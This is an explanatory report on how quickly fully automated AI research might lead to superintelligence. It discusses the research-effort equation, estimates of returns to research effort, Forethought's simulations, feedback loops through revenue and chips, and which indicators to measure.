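# Leading indicators of how fast automated AI research would reach superhuman systems

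## What is the interval, and what counts as a leading indicator of it?

Automated AI research means using AI systems to build better AI systems by writing code, running experiments, interpreting results and choosing what to try next. The leading AI companies already hand parts of this work to their own models. If they continue, they may reach full automation of AI research, the point at which AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company without loss of output. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would come somewhere after that. The interval is the time between full automation and superintelligence, and guesses at its length differ enormously. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers was deliberately cautious and allowed decades for each step up from human-level AI, though he thought "years" was also a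 reasonable guess. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that the first systems able to automate the research could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, without new hardware.

The length of the interval matters because it determines how much time people have to test each new system and fix its flaws before a stronger one replaces it. A faster process also makes bigger jumps from one release to the next. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that society then loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause.

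### Where the interval starts and ends

Writers define the start of the interval slightly differently. Forethought places it at the point when AI systems can substitute for any remote research worker at the leading companies, which excludes staff who must work on site in a data centre. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also requires that AI make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. The paper calls this automatability rather than automation, because slow adoption or regulation could keep people in their jobs well after AI could do the work.

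A bigger difficulty is that AI does not reach human level at all research tasks at once. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, arranges these tasks as a ladder, with engineering (coding, debugging, managing clusters of machines) at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then ideation, and strategy and leadership at the top. AI systems do not master them in that order. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that in some situations AI already predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work, a skill high on the ladder. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks, at the bottom of the ladder, that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. "Human-level at AI research" therefore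 has no single date. Full automation requires AI to master every task, and new tasks may keep appearing. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which each round of automation exposes new kinds of work that only people can do, so research speeds up but still needs people.

The end point of the interval is defined even more loosely than the start. Chalmers asks for a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad (2024), in the sceptical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes two other writers who set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Suppose that intelligence had a numerical scale, which Thorstad grants only for the sake of argument, and that it doubled every two years. A hundredfold gain would take about thirteen years and a thousandfold gain about twenty, so the range within that one definition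 would move the date by nearly seven years.

Uneven progress across fields also makes the end of the interval hard to define. Chan and colleagues expect that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it does so generally. Some participants in Toner's workshop thought it obvious that a system good enough to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected a lag, because skill at biology or at running a company might require data from those fields and slow trial and error in the real world. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones doing so. If a superhuman system must surpass humans at nearly all intellectual work, the interval lasts until AI catches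 up in the slower fields.

### What goes into AI progress

A new AI model has five main ingredients: researchers, experimental compute, algorithms, data and training compute. Researchers propose ideas and test them using experimental compute, which is processing power spent on research runs rather than on the final training of a released model. The company adds ideas that pass these tests to its algorithms, which include the design of the network, the training procedure and many small tricks related to both. It then applies those algorithms to data to train the model it will release, and the processing power used for this is the training compute. More training compute alone can improve a model a lot. GPT-3, in Forethought's account, was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, and it could write working code where GPT-2 mostly produced gibberish.

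Automation changes the first ingredient, research labour, because AI systems that do research run on chips, so compute supplies labour as well as experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, one leading developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies currently employ thousands. Better algorithms produce better models, which do more of the research that leads to better algorithms. Estimating how strongly this loop reinforces itself requires formal models, which need units of measurement.

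Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of matching GPT-2 at predicting text, for which the training compute needed fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The rate of improvement depends heavily on the task. In image recognition, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold over the seven years from 2012 to 2019, according to OpenAI figures cited by Forethought.

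Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company uses three times as much training compute as last year and its algorithms are twice as efficient, it has six times the effective compute. This measure is useful because it puts progress from buying more compute and from discovering better algorithms on one scale.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Suppose a company increases its number of researchers by 1%, changes nothing else, and its algorithms improve 0.5% faster. The elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to researchers is then 0.5. If it stayed at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the speed of progress by $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4. For output $Y$ and input $X$, the elasticity is $\partial \log Y / \partial \log X$, the slope of output against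 input on logarithmic axes. This slope can change as the input grows. For example, a company with plenty of researchers but too few chips may gain almost nothing from hiring another researcher.

Capability itself is harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge the index's flaws but use it to ask how much more productive AI research becomes when the best model gains one point. If each point raised research productivity by 10%, a ten-point gain would multiply it by $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6.

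Algorithmic efficiency is an incomplete indicator of the interval, which ends when machines can do what no person can. Efficiency measures how little compute a company needs to match a level of performance that somebody has already reached. Ord makes this criticism of the usual formal models. When the growing quantity is efficiency, the model describes a growing number of AI workers, none of them any smarter, which he calls an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". He still regards it as something of a lower bound, since the workers could also make their successors smarter. Forethought replies that a company can usually turn efficiency gains into smarter systems by using the compute it saves to train a larger one. That seems right for language models so far, but it is a much weaker guide to how many doublings of efficiency separate an expert from a superintelligence, which nobody has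 yet measured.

### Good's argument and its missing step

The expectation of a short interval goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, also cited as 1964 or 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

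"Unquestionably" is too strong. Even if each machine can design a better one, it may not be much better or arrive soon. Chalmers, who defends the argument, says the missing assumption is the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also shows how the thesis might fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine is better than its maker, as Good said, but the total gain over the infinite series is only about 21%.

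There is good reason to take that possibility seriously. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, and the industry made up the difference with far more labour and capital.

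The chip example also gives some support to Good's argument. Progress held steady because effort grew, and an automated laboratory can grow its effort very fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that at full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the AI research workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Good's argument is therefore missing a comparison between the rate at which ideas get harder to find and the rate at which AI adds to the effort of finding them. Either rate could be higher, and even if effort grows fast enough, a shortage of something else, such as compute for experiments, could hold the process back.

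Arguments about this process often go wrong because people mean different things by its name, "recursive self-improvement", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised in the 2000s. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill list the different uses in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to its own improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for improvement that runs with no humans involved. Ord uses it for all of these, including gains that quickly fizzle out. So two people can agree that recursive self-improvement has begun while one expects superintelligence in a year and the other expects slightly better coding tools.

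Cunningham and colleagues drop the phrase as a technical term and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. "Intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean capabilities going to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it to mean AI compressing years of advances into months or less. If AI produced five years of advances in six months and progress then stopped, that would meet only Chan and colleagues' definition.

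### Three kinds of measurement

A leading indicator has to be measurable before the thing it predicts, and here we want to predict both when the interval starts and how long it lasts. Tests of what AI can do are the clearest example of an indicator of when it starts. Toner and colleagues class benchmarks as potential leading indicators because a model has a capability before anyone puts it to use. A model that can finish a month-long research project is presumably nearer to full automation than one that can manage an afternoon's work. But being near full automation doesn't imply that the interval will be short, since a company could automate all its research next year and then spend two decades on a plateau. The warning may also come late, because there may be little data on the highest levels of capability until shortly before full automation. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring the time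 between successive levels as a partial substitute.

Other measurements forecast how long the interval will last. They cover the two rates that Good's argument did not compare, and anything that might slow or stop the loop. Researchers can estimate these from past progress, years before any company fully automates AI research, if they assume that automated researchers will run into the same limits as human ones.

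Other indicators show that acceleration is already under way. Chan and colleagues roughly separate these from predictive indicators in their proposal for what companies should report to governments. Returns to research effort and bottlenecks would help governments judge how likely an explosion is. The fraction of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of efficiency gains would help them detect its onset. Evidence of onset is the most direct, but it arrives later than evidence of likelihood, and internal company records can lag even further. For example, Toner and colleagues note that AI could sideline a company's researchers before its hiring and firing patterns changed.

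A single measurement can do more than one of these jobs. AI's share of research work, for instance, bears on the starting date and may also show that the loop has begun to turn. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue for reading metrics in combination, since none of them tracks automation or its effects perfectly. Six are worth close examination:

- Returns to research effort: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to the effort that goes into it (forecasts length).
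- Dependence on compute: how far algorithmic progress stalls when researchers multiply and experimental compute does not (forecasts length).
- AI's share of research work: how much of the research inside AI companies AI does in place of people (forecasts the start, and may show acceleration).
- Uplift: the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a researcher's output (forecasts the start, and helps to gauge the strength of the loop).
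- Task horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% (forecasts the start).
- Pace of progress: how quickly the ECI, algorithmic efficiency and similar measures are rising (shows acceleration).

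## Which quantities decide how long the interval lasts?

To turn measurements like these into a length of time, a forecaster needs a model of how research effort produces progress. Most forecasters adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how a society's researchers add to its stock of technology. They replace technology with algorithmic efficiency. The ratio of the equation's two exponents determines whether a fully automated laboratory speeds up or slows down.

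### The research equation

Write $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, $E$ for research effort and $\dot A$ for the efficiency that researchers add per unit of time. Then

$$\dot A = a\,E^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where $a$ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If it were 1, twice the effort would produce twice as many improvements. Economists usually put it lower, because people duplicate each other's work and lose time to coordination, a problem they call "stepping on toes". At $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

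The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the growth rate of efficiency:

$$g_A = \frac{\dot A}{A} = a\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

If effort stays the same, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. With $\beta = 0.5$, a company that has quadrupled its efficiency without hiring anyone improves at half its original percentage rate.

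Progress stays steady only if effort grows fast enough to cancel this decline. In symbols, $\lambda g_E = \beta g_A$, where $g_E$ is the growth rate of effort. Rearranging gives the returns to research effort:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

So researchers can estimate $r$ from history without knowing $\lambda$ or $\beta$ separately. If efficiency doubles twice in the time effort takes to double once, and the pace is steady, $r$ is 2.

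While humans do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire. Full automation ties effort to efficiency. A company with a fixed stock of chips that makes its algorithms twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so $E$ rises in proportion to $A$. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

$$g_A = k\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

with $k$ another constant. The growth rate now rises with efficiency if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, which is the same as $r$ above 1. If $r$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If $r$ is below 1, efficiency keeps improving but at a falling rate. Ord points out how much work the substitution does: with a fixed number of researchers, Jones's equation does not even allow exponential growth.

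The substitution leaves out the chips that experiments need and any gain in how smart each AI researcher is.

### How long a run of doublings takes

The equation also gives the time that each doubling of efficiency takes compared with the one before. The ratio is $2^{\beta-\lambda}$, or equivalently $2^{\lambda(1/r-1)}$. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.6 and that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The totals are then:

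| $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 4.4 months | 7.5 months | 11 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 6.2 months | 17 months | 64 months |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. Even at $r = 0.8$, where progress slows from the first month, the company completes them in under a year and a half.

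If the first doubling takes half a month, every total in the table halves. A company with $r = 0.8$ and this faster start finishes ten doublings in about 8.3 months. With the slower start, a company with $r = 1$ would finish later than that, and one with $r = 1.2$ would finish less than a month earlier. So over a modest number of doublings, the starting speed can matter more than whether $r$ is just above or just below 1.

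Over longer runs, $r$ matters much more. Twenty doublings, a gain of about a million times, take 11 months at $r = 1.2$ and more than five years at $r = 0.8$. At $r = 1.2$, the equation allows infinitely many doublings within about 15 months, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real one, because some limit would stop the process first. A forecast of the interval therefore needs a starting speed, a value of $r$, the number of doublings between an expert-level AI and superintelligence, and some idea of whether that many doublings are possible.

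### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates most of these quantities and simulates what follows. The simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The number of chips then stays fixed, and all further progress comes from software, which Forethought defines to include data, fine-tuning and the tools built around a model as well as algorithmic efficiency. Forethought counts software as doubled when an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would.

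The initial speed-up is far smaller than 900, because the new researchers share the same chips for their experiments. Forethought gives labour and experimental compute equal weight in research effort. Under that assumption, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of progress by $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers adds a factor of only $30^{0.3}$, or 2.8, because they also duplicate some of each other's work. Together the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast. Five AI researchers surveyed guessed that overall AI progress would speed up by a factor of 2 to 20. Their average of 5 corresponds to about 10 for software alone, since Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software. Forethought estimates a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Its estimate is on the low side partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

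For $r$, Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, obtained by repeatedly adjusting one value measured in computer vision. This $r$ covers only labour. Because experimental compute stays fixed, only half of research effort responds to better software, which halves the exponent on labour from 0.6 to 0.3 and makes the acceleration gentler. At $r = 1.2$, if the first doubling takes one month, ten doublings take 8.6 months in total instead of 7.5. The definition of $r$ also matters when comparing papers. Forethought's median values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are 0.6 and 0.25, so an $r$ that counted all research effort, including compute, would be 2.4.

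The distance to the limits of software is the least certain input. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about $10^{28}$ arithmetic operations, against roughly $10^{24}$ for everything a person learns in a lifetime. It widens this gap of four orders of magnitude to a range of two to six. It then guesses how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning. For example, the brain may get too little data for its size, which could account for a factor of 10 to 100,000, and better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300. Such guesses add up to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, and Forethought cuts the top to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. The two ranges total 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year.

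The limit affects the simulation long before software reaches it. Forethought lowers $r$ by the same amount with every doubling, so that $r$ reaches zero at the limit. If $r$ starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit. In the median case, progress therefore accelerates for less than two of the eleven years' worth of improvement available, then slows.

Forethought drew values at random from these ranges and ran the simulation many times. It reports how often the explosion squeezed several years of AI progress, at the recent rate, into a short period:

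| AI progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The 60% in the table depends less on acceleration than it seems to. Because software accounts for half of recent progress, three years of AI progress require six years of software progress. A steady eightfold speed-up produces eight years of software progress in one year, so the median case passes the three-year mark even without further acceleration. To fit ten years of AI progress into one year, the eightfold speed-up would have to more than double, which requires both a high $r$ and distant limits.

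Very little of this rests on direct measurement. The range for $r$ runs from a third of the median to three times the median, and that choice alone produces Forethought's estimate of a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up. Even the recent pace of software progress is partly a judgement. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. Forethought shortens this to six months to allow for improvements made after the main training run, then to three because it thinks smarter AI researchers contribute more than extra copies. Forethought calls the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warns against trusting the specific numbers.

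Forethought also tested a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 18% to 32%. This increase is probably because Forethought used a higher median $r$ of 1.7 and put the limits three orders of magnitude further away, since this version starts earlier.

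These probabilities describe years of progress, so applying them requires an estimate of how many years' worth separate full automation from superintelligence. In Forethought's comparison, six years of progress at the recent pace would multiply effective compute by a million. Using an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Forethought suggests that this could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million superhuman ones, each thinking four times as fast as before. Each would surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a median one. If that counts as superintelligence, Forethought's table puts the chance of an interval under a year between 20% and 60%. Growth in the number of chips would raise that chance. *AI 2027*, which starts from how long humans would need to build superhuman AI unaided, forecasts a faster explosion. Forethought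 gives about a 20% chance to anything faster than *AI 2027*'s median scenario.

### Before full automation: a condition with three parts

Forethought's main simulation starts with AI doing all the research. Today AI does only part of it, so companies and governments also need a test for whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues derive a test that uses $r$ and two elasticities: the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, and the response of research effort to capability, $\varepsilon_{E,C}$.

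Suppose that algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Capability rises by $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ percent, and research effort then rises by $\varepsilon_{E,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A}$ percent. By the research equation, the extra effort pushes the growth rate of efficiency up by $\lambda$ times that amount. But improvements have also become harder to find, which pulls the growth rate down by $\beta$ percent. Growth speeds up if the push is stronger than the pull. Dividing both by $\beta$ gives the condition

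$$r \times \varepsilon_{E,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The earlier rule that $r$ must exceed 1 applies only when doubling efficiency exactly doubles research effort, because the two elasticities then multiply to 1. If effort less than doubles, perhaps because humans still do most of the work, the threshold for $r$ is higher than 1. If effort more than doubles because new models are much smarter, progress can accelerate even with $r$ below 1.

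Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year. Among past models, each doubling of training compute came with a gain of about 4.5 points on the ECI, their measure of capability, and they assume that doubling efficiency adds the same amount. In their units, this makes $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ about 6.5. To meet the condition, one extra ECI point must then raise research effort by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

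This threshold is the old rule in different units. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, and at the threshold rate of 15% per point, 4.5 points double research effort, which is what a company with $r = 1$ needs to keep its pace. (The 15% is a logarithmic rate, like continuously compounded interest. As an ordinary percentage it is nearer 17%.) Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7. On these numbers, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive on the logarithmic measure.

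The threshold depends heavily on $r$, falling from about 31% at $r = 0.5$ to 8% at $r = 2$. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the recent gain at roughly 9% per point, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration at $r = 1$ but would be enough at $r = 2$. An error in $r$ well within the usual range of disagreement could therefore reverse the conclusion.

How strongly research effort responds to capability is the hardest of these quantities to measure. Nobody has published a study of how much research output rises with each ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it indirectly from company budgets. If a company spends its money well, 1% more AI labour should raise its research effort by 1% times AI labour's share of the research budget. To convert ECI points into AI labour, they use a figure from older research on how developers can trade training compute against inference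 compute, the processing power used to run a finished model. By that figure, one ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more inference compute.

On these figures, the threshold looks hard to reach. At 30%, a company would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers before one ECI point raised its effort by 15%, and at 15% it would need to spend the whole budget. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share companies spend this way. The share may be changing fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The 15% to 30% range is also weak evidence, because it combines two studies that used different tasks and model generations.

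A company that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose that training has two stages, each using half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that stage's compute tenfold, the total falls from 100 units to 55, and overall efficiency rises about 1.8 times. Even if the stage needed no compute at all, efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other stage too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models run faster, and least in designing new architectures, where testing an idea takes more. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can be improved at most twofold.

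The condition concerns algorithmic efficiency, which could accelerate without capability accelerating if each further doubling of efficiency added fewer ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this is happening, because ECI scores have risen by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of training compute across a very wide range.

### How long one trip round the loop takes

All these equations model progress as continuous, with each improvement contributing to research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a company may have to train, test and deploy a new model before it can benefit from an improvement. Ord calls the time for one full cycle the generation time and argues that modellers have neglected it.

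In the table of doublings above, the tenth doubling at $r = 1.2$ takes about 16 days. But if every doubling needed a new three-month training run, ten doublings would take two and a half years, however high $r$ was. Ord shows that with a fixed generation time no rate of improvement can produce a singularity, because only finitely many generations fit into any period and each adds a finite gain. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

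A company can shorten its generation time by using some of its efficiency gains to train models faster instead of making them smarter. In Forethought's simulation of this tradeoff, the pace of progress doubles after every six doublings of software instead of every five, because the extra doubling is used to halve training time. This changed the probabilities in Forethought's table by at most two percentage points.

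The two results are compatible. Ord's argument rules out infinite growth, but the interval ends after a finite gain, and a few large jumps between generations could produce that gain. Forethought assumes that a company can keep shortening its training runs throughout the explosion. If runs shorter than a few weeks aren't useful, or if people insist on months of safety testing between models, the generation time would lengthen the interval even when $r$ is well above 1.

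### The slower loop through revenue and chips

So far we have assumed that the number of chips stays fixed. But better models bring in more revenue, companies spend part of it on chips, and the chips make the next models better. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of research sectors whose discoveries make research in the other sectors more productive. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research with only 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

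Cunningham and colleagues extend their three-part condition within the same framework. The strengths of the separate loops add up, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7. That is too weak to accelerate progress by itself, but a strength of 0.4 from the economic loops would bring the total to 1.1. The economic loops work partly through better data and chips for training, and partly through chips for experiments and for running AI researchers.

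The loop through training chips also has a threshold. It can sustain acceleration without better algorithms if spending power rises fast enough with capability. With the same value of 6.5, each ECI point would have to raise spending power by about 15%. The economy as a whole is far from that at present. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. A single AI company could more plausibly reach the threshold, because its revenue can grow much faster than the economy. Revenue at such companies has grown about threefold a year. But investors fund most of their spending, so it depends on expectations about future models as well as on how good the current ones are.

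The economic loop is also slow, because companies have to manufacture chips and build data centres and power supplies to run them. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggests that feedback loops outside algorithmic progress may take 5 to 20 years, while the algorithmic loop might take months. Local opposition can add to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

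The economic loop's effect on the interval therefore depends on the software loop. If the software loop is strong, AI could reach superintelligence before many new chips arrive. If it stalls early, the interval lasts about as long as it takes to build the additional compute needed.

### What to measure

The table below matches each parameter to something that companies or outside researchers could observe.

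| Parameter | What to observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort ($r$) | Growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by growth of research effort, with staff, experimental compute and inference compute weighted by their share of spending | Companies do not publish these shares, and the ratio equals $r$ only while progress is steady |
| Gains from parallel effort ($\lambda$) | Research managers' estimates of how much faster they would progress with twice the staff and twice the compute | Managers would be guessing about a situation they have not seen |
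| Starting speed | Recent doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, divided by the expected speed-up at full automation | Only the doubling time is measurable in advance |
| Doublings needed for superintelligence | How much more capable past increases in effective compute have made models | The trend may not continue beyond human level |
| Distance to the limits of software | Training compute of the best AI systems compared with estimates for human learning | Nobody knows how far human learning is from the best possible |
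| Response of research effort to capability | Rise in research output per ECI point, or the share of research budgets spent on running AI | No direct study exists, and companies keep their budgets private |
| Response of capability to algorithmic efficiency | ECI points gained per doubling of training compute | Better algorithms may not have the same effect as more compute |
| Generation time | Length of training runs and time between successive models inside a company | Public release dates may lag behind internal use |
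| Strength of the economic loop | Growth in revenue, investment and chip purchases as models improve | Investors respond to expectations as well as to capability |

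## Do the returns to research effort outweigh diminishing returns?

Researchers estimate the returns to research effort by dividing the growth rate of a technology's efficiency by the growth rate of the effort behind it. Every estimate comes from research that people did, because no company has fully automated research yet. A result above 1 therefore points to acceleration after full automation only if AI researchers face the same returns as human ones and no other input runs short.

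### Dividing one growth rate by another

The American economy is a simple example. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyse data that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues collected to test whether ideas are getting harder to find. The output is total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines don't explain, and it grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014. The input is a rough measure of the number of researchers, calculated as spending on intellectual property divided by the wages of highly educated workers, and it grew by 5.15% a year. So $r$ is about 1.41/5.15, or 0.27, which means each doubling of productivity took nearly four doublings of research effort.

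AI progress is too fast for simple percentages, so the calculation uses logarithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, its growth rate is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 per year.

Dividing one growth rate by the other is exact only when both rates have been steady for long enough. Erdil and colleagues show that it also works fairly well with uneven growth if effort keeps rising and $\lambda$, the gain from parallel effort, is large. If $\lambda$ is small, progress adjusts slowly to a change in effort, and the ratio can be misleading.

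A more careful method fits the whole research equation to yearly data. But American productivity and research effort rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data contain only about three years' worth of independent information for separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The ratio of the two is easier to estimate. Erdil and colleagues get 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.06, after discarding the fits in which more research slows progress.

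They also tested whether research effort, measured this way, affects productivity at all, and could not rule out that it has no effect (p = 0.13). There are good reasons to believe that research drives productivity, but this dataset, one of the best known in the field, adds little evidence for it. Estimates for AI usually use much less data.

### Estimates for software

The best software data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers update it frequently and estimate how much each new version gains in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. Erdil and colleagues convert these gains into efficiency gains using Stockfish's own figures, in which doubling the computing time adds about 99 Elo points. They measure research effort by the number of tests that developers run on proposed changes. The resulting $r$ is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so it is only a little more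 than one standard error below the threshold of 1.

For each of four other kinds of software, the only output data was an average growth rate over several years. The researchers started with a wide range of possible values for the equation's parameters and updated it using that rate. They measured effort by counting the people who published relevant papers. The table gives their central estimates, some taken from Forethought's account of the work.

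| Field | What improved | Measure of effort | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | Total factor productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Computer chess | Computing time for a given strength | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | Efficiency of solvers | Authors of papers | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Training compute | Authors of papers | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
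| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Training data needed | Authors of papers | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | Efficiency of solvers | Authors of papers | 3.5 |

None of the software estimates differs from 1 by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the paper, gives chess the most weight because the chess data are the best. Forethought prefers computer vision because it is closer to modern AI. Both reasons are sound, but vision has only one data point, so nobody can check whether the research equation fits.

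The estimates also measure different kinds of efficiency. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one needs while working, but the vision figure measures the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure measures the data needed to learn. This mismatch matters less if companies spend their training savings on more capable models, as Forethought expects.

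Forethought then adjusts the vision figure upwards. Gains from better training algorithms multiply with other gains, such as those from fine-tuning and methods that make a model run faster, which Forethought thinks could raise $r$ by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss could plausibly double it again. This produces a best guess of 1 to 4, which Forethought cuts to between 0.5 and 2 because chips would stay fixed in a software-only explosion. Neither upward adjustment comes from a direct measurement of $r$. If research effort on fine-tuning and similar work also grew unusually fast, the adjustment for it should be smaller.

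A value of $r$ well above 1 would not be unusual for computing. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though it warns that both may be too high. These estimates are consistent with the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity in semiconductors. If chips doubled in density every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times. Keeping that pace with productivity down eighteen-fold took about eighteen times the effort, or a little over four doublings. The ratio of density doublings to effort doublings is about 5, so $r$ can stay far above 1 even as ideas get much harder to find.

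### Estimates from inside AI companies

AI companies' growth gives a more direct estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues base their $r$ of about 1 on it. Staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. By one estimate they cite, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. If the other two thirds is compute and staff grows 2.5-fold a year, effort weighted by spending grows about threefold a year, about as fast as efficiency.

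OpenAI's figures give almost the same estimate. From 2022 to 2025, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With the same weights, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, which makes $r$ about 0.96.

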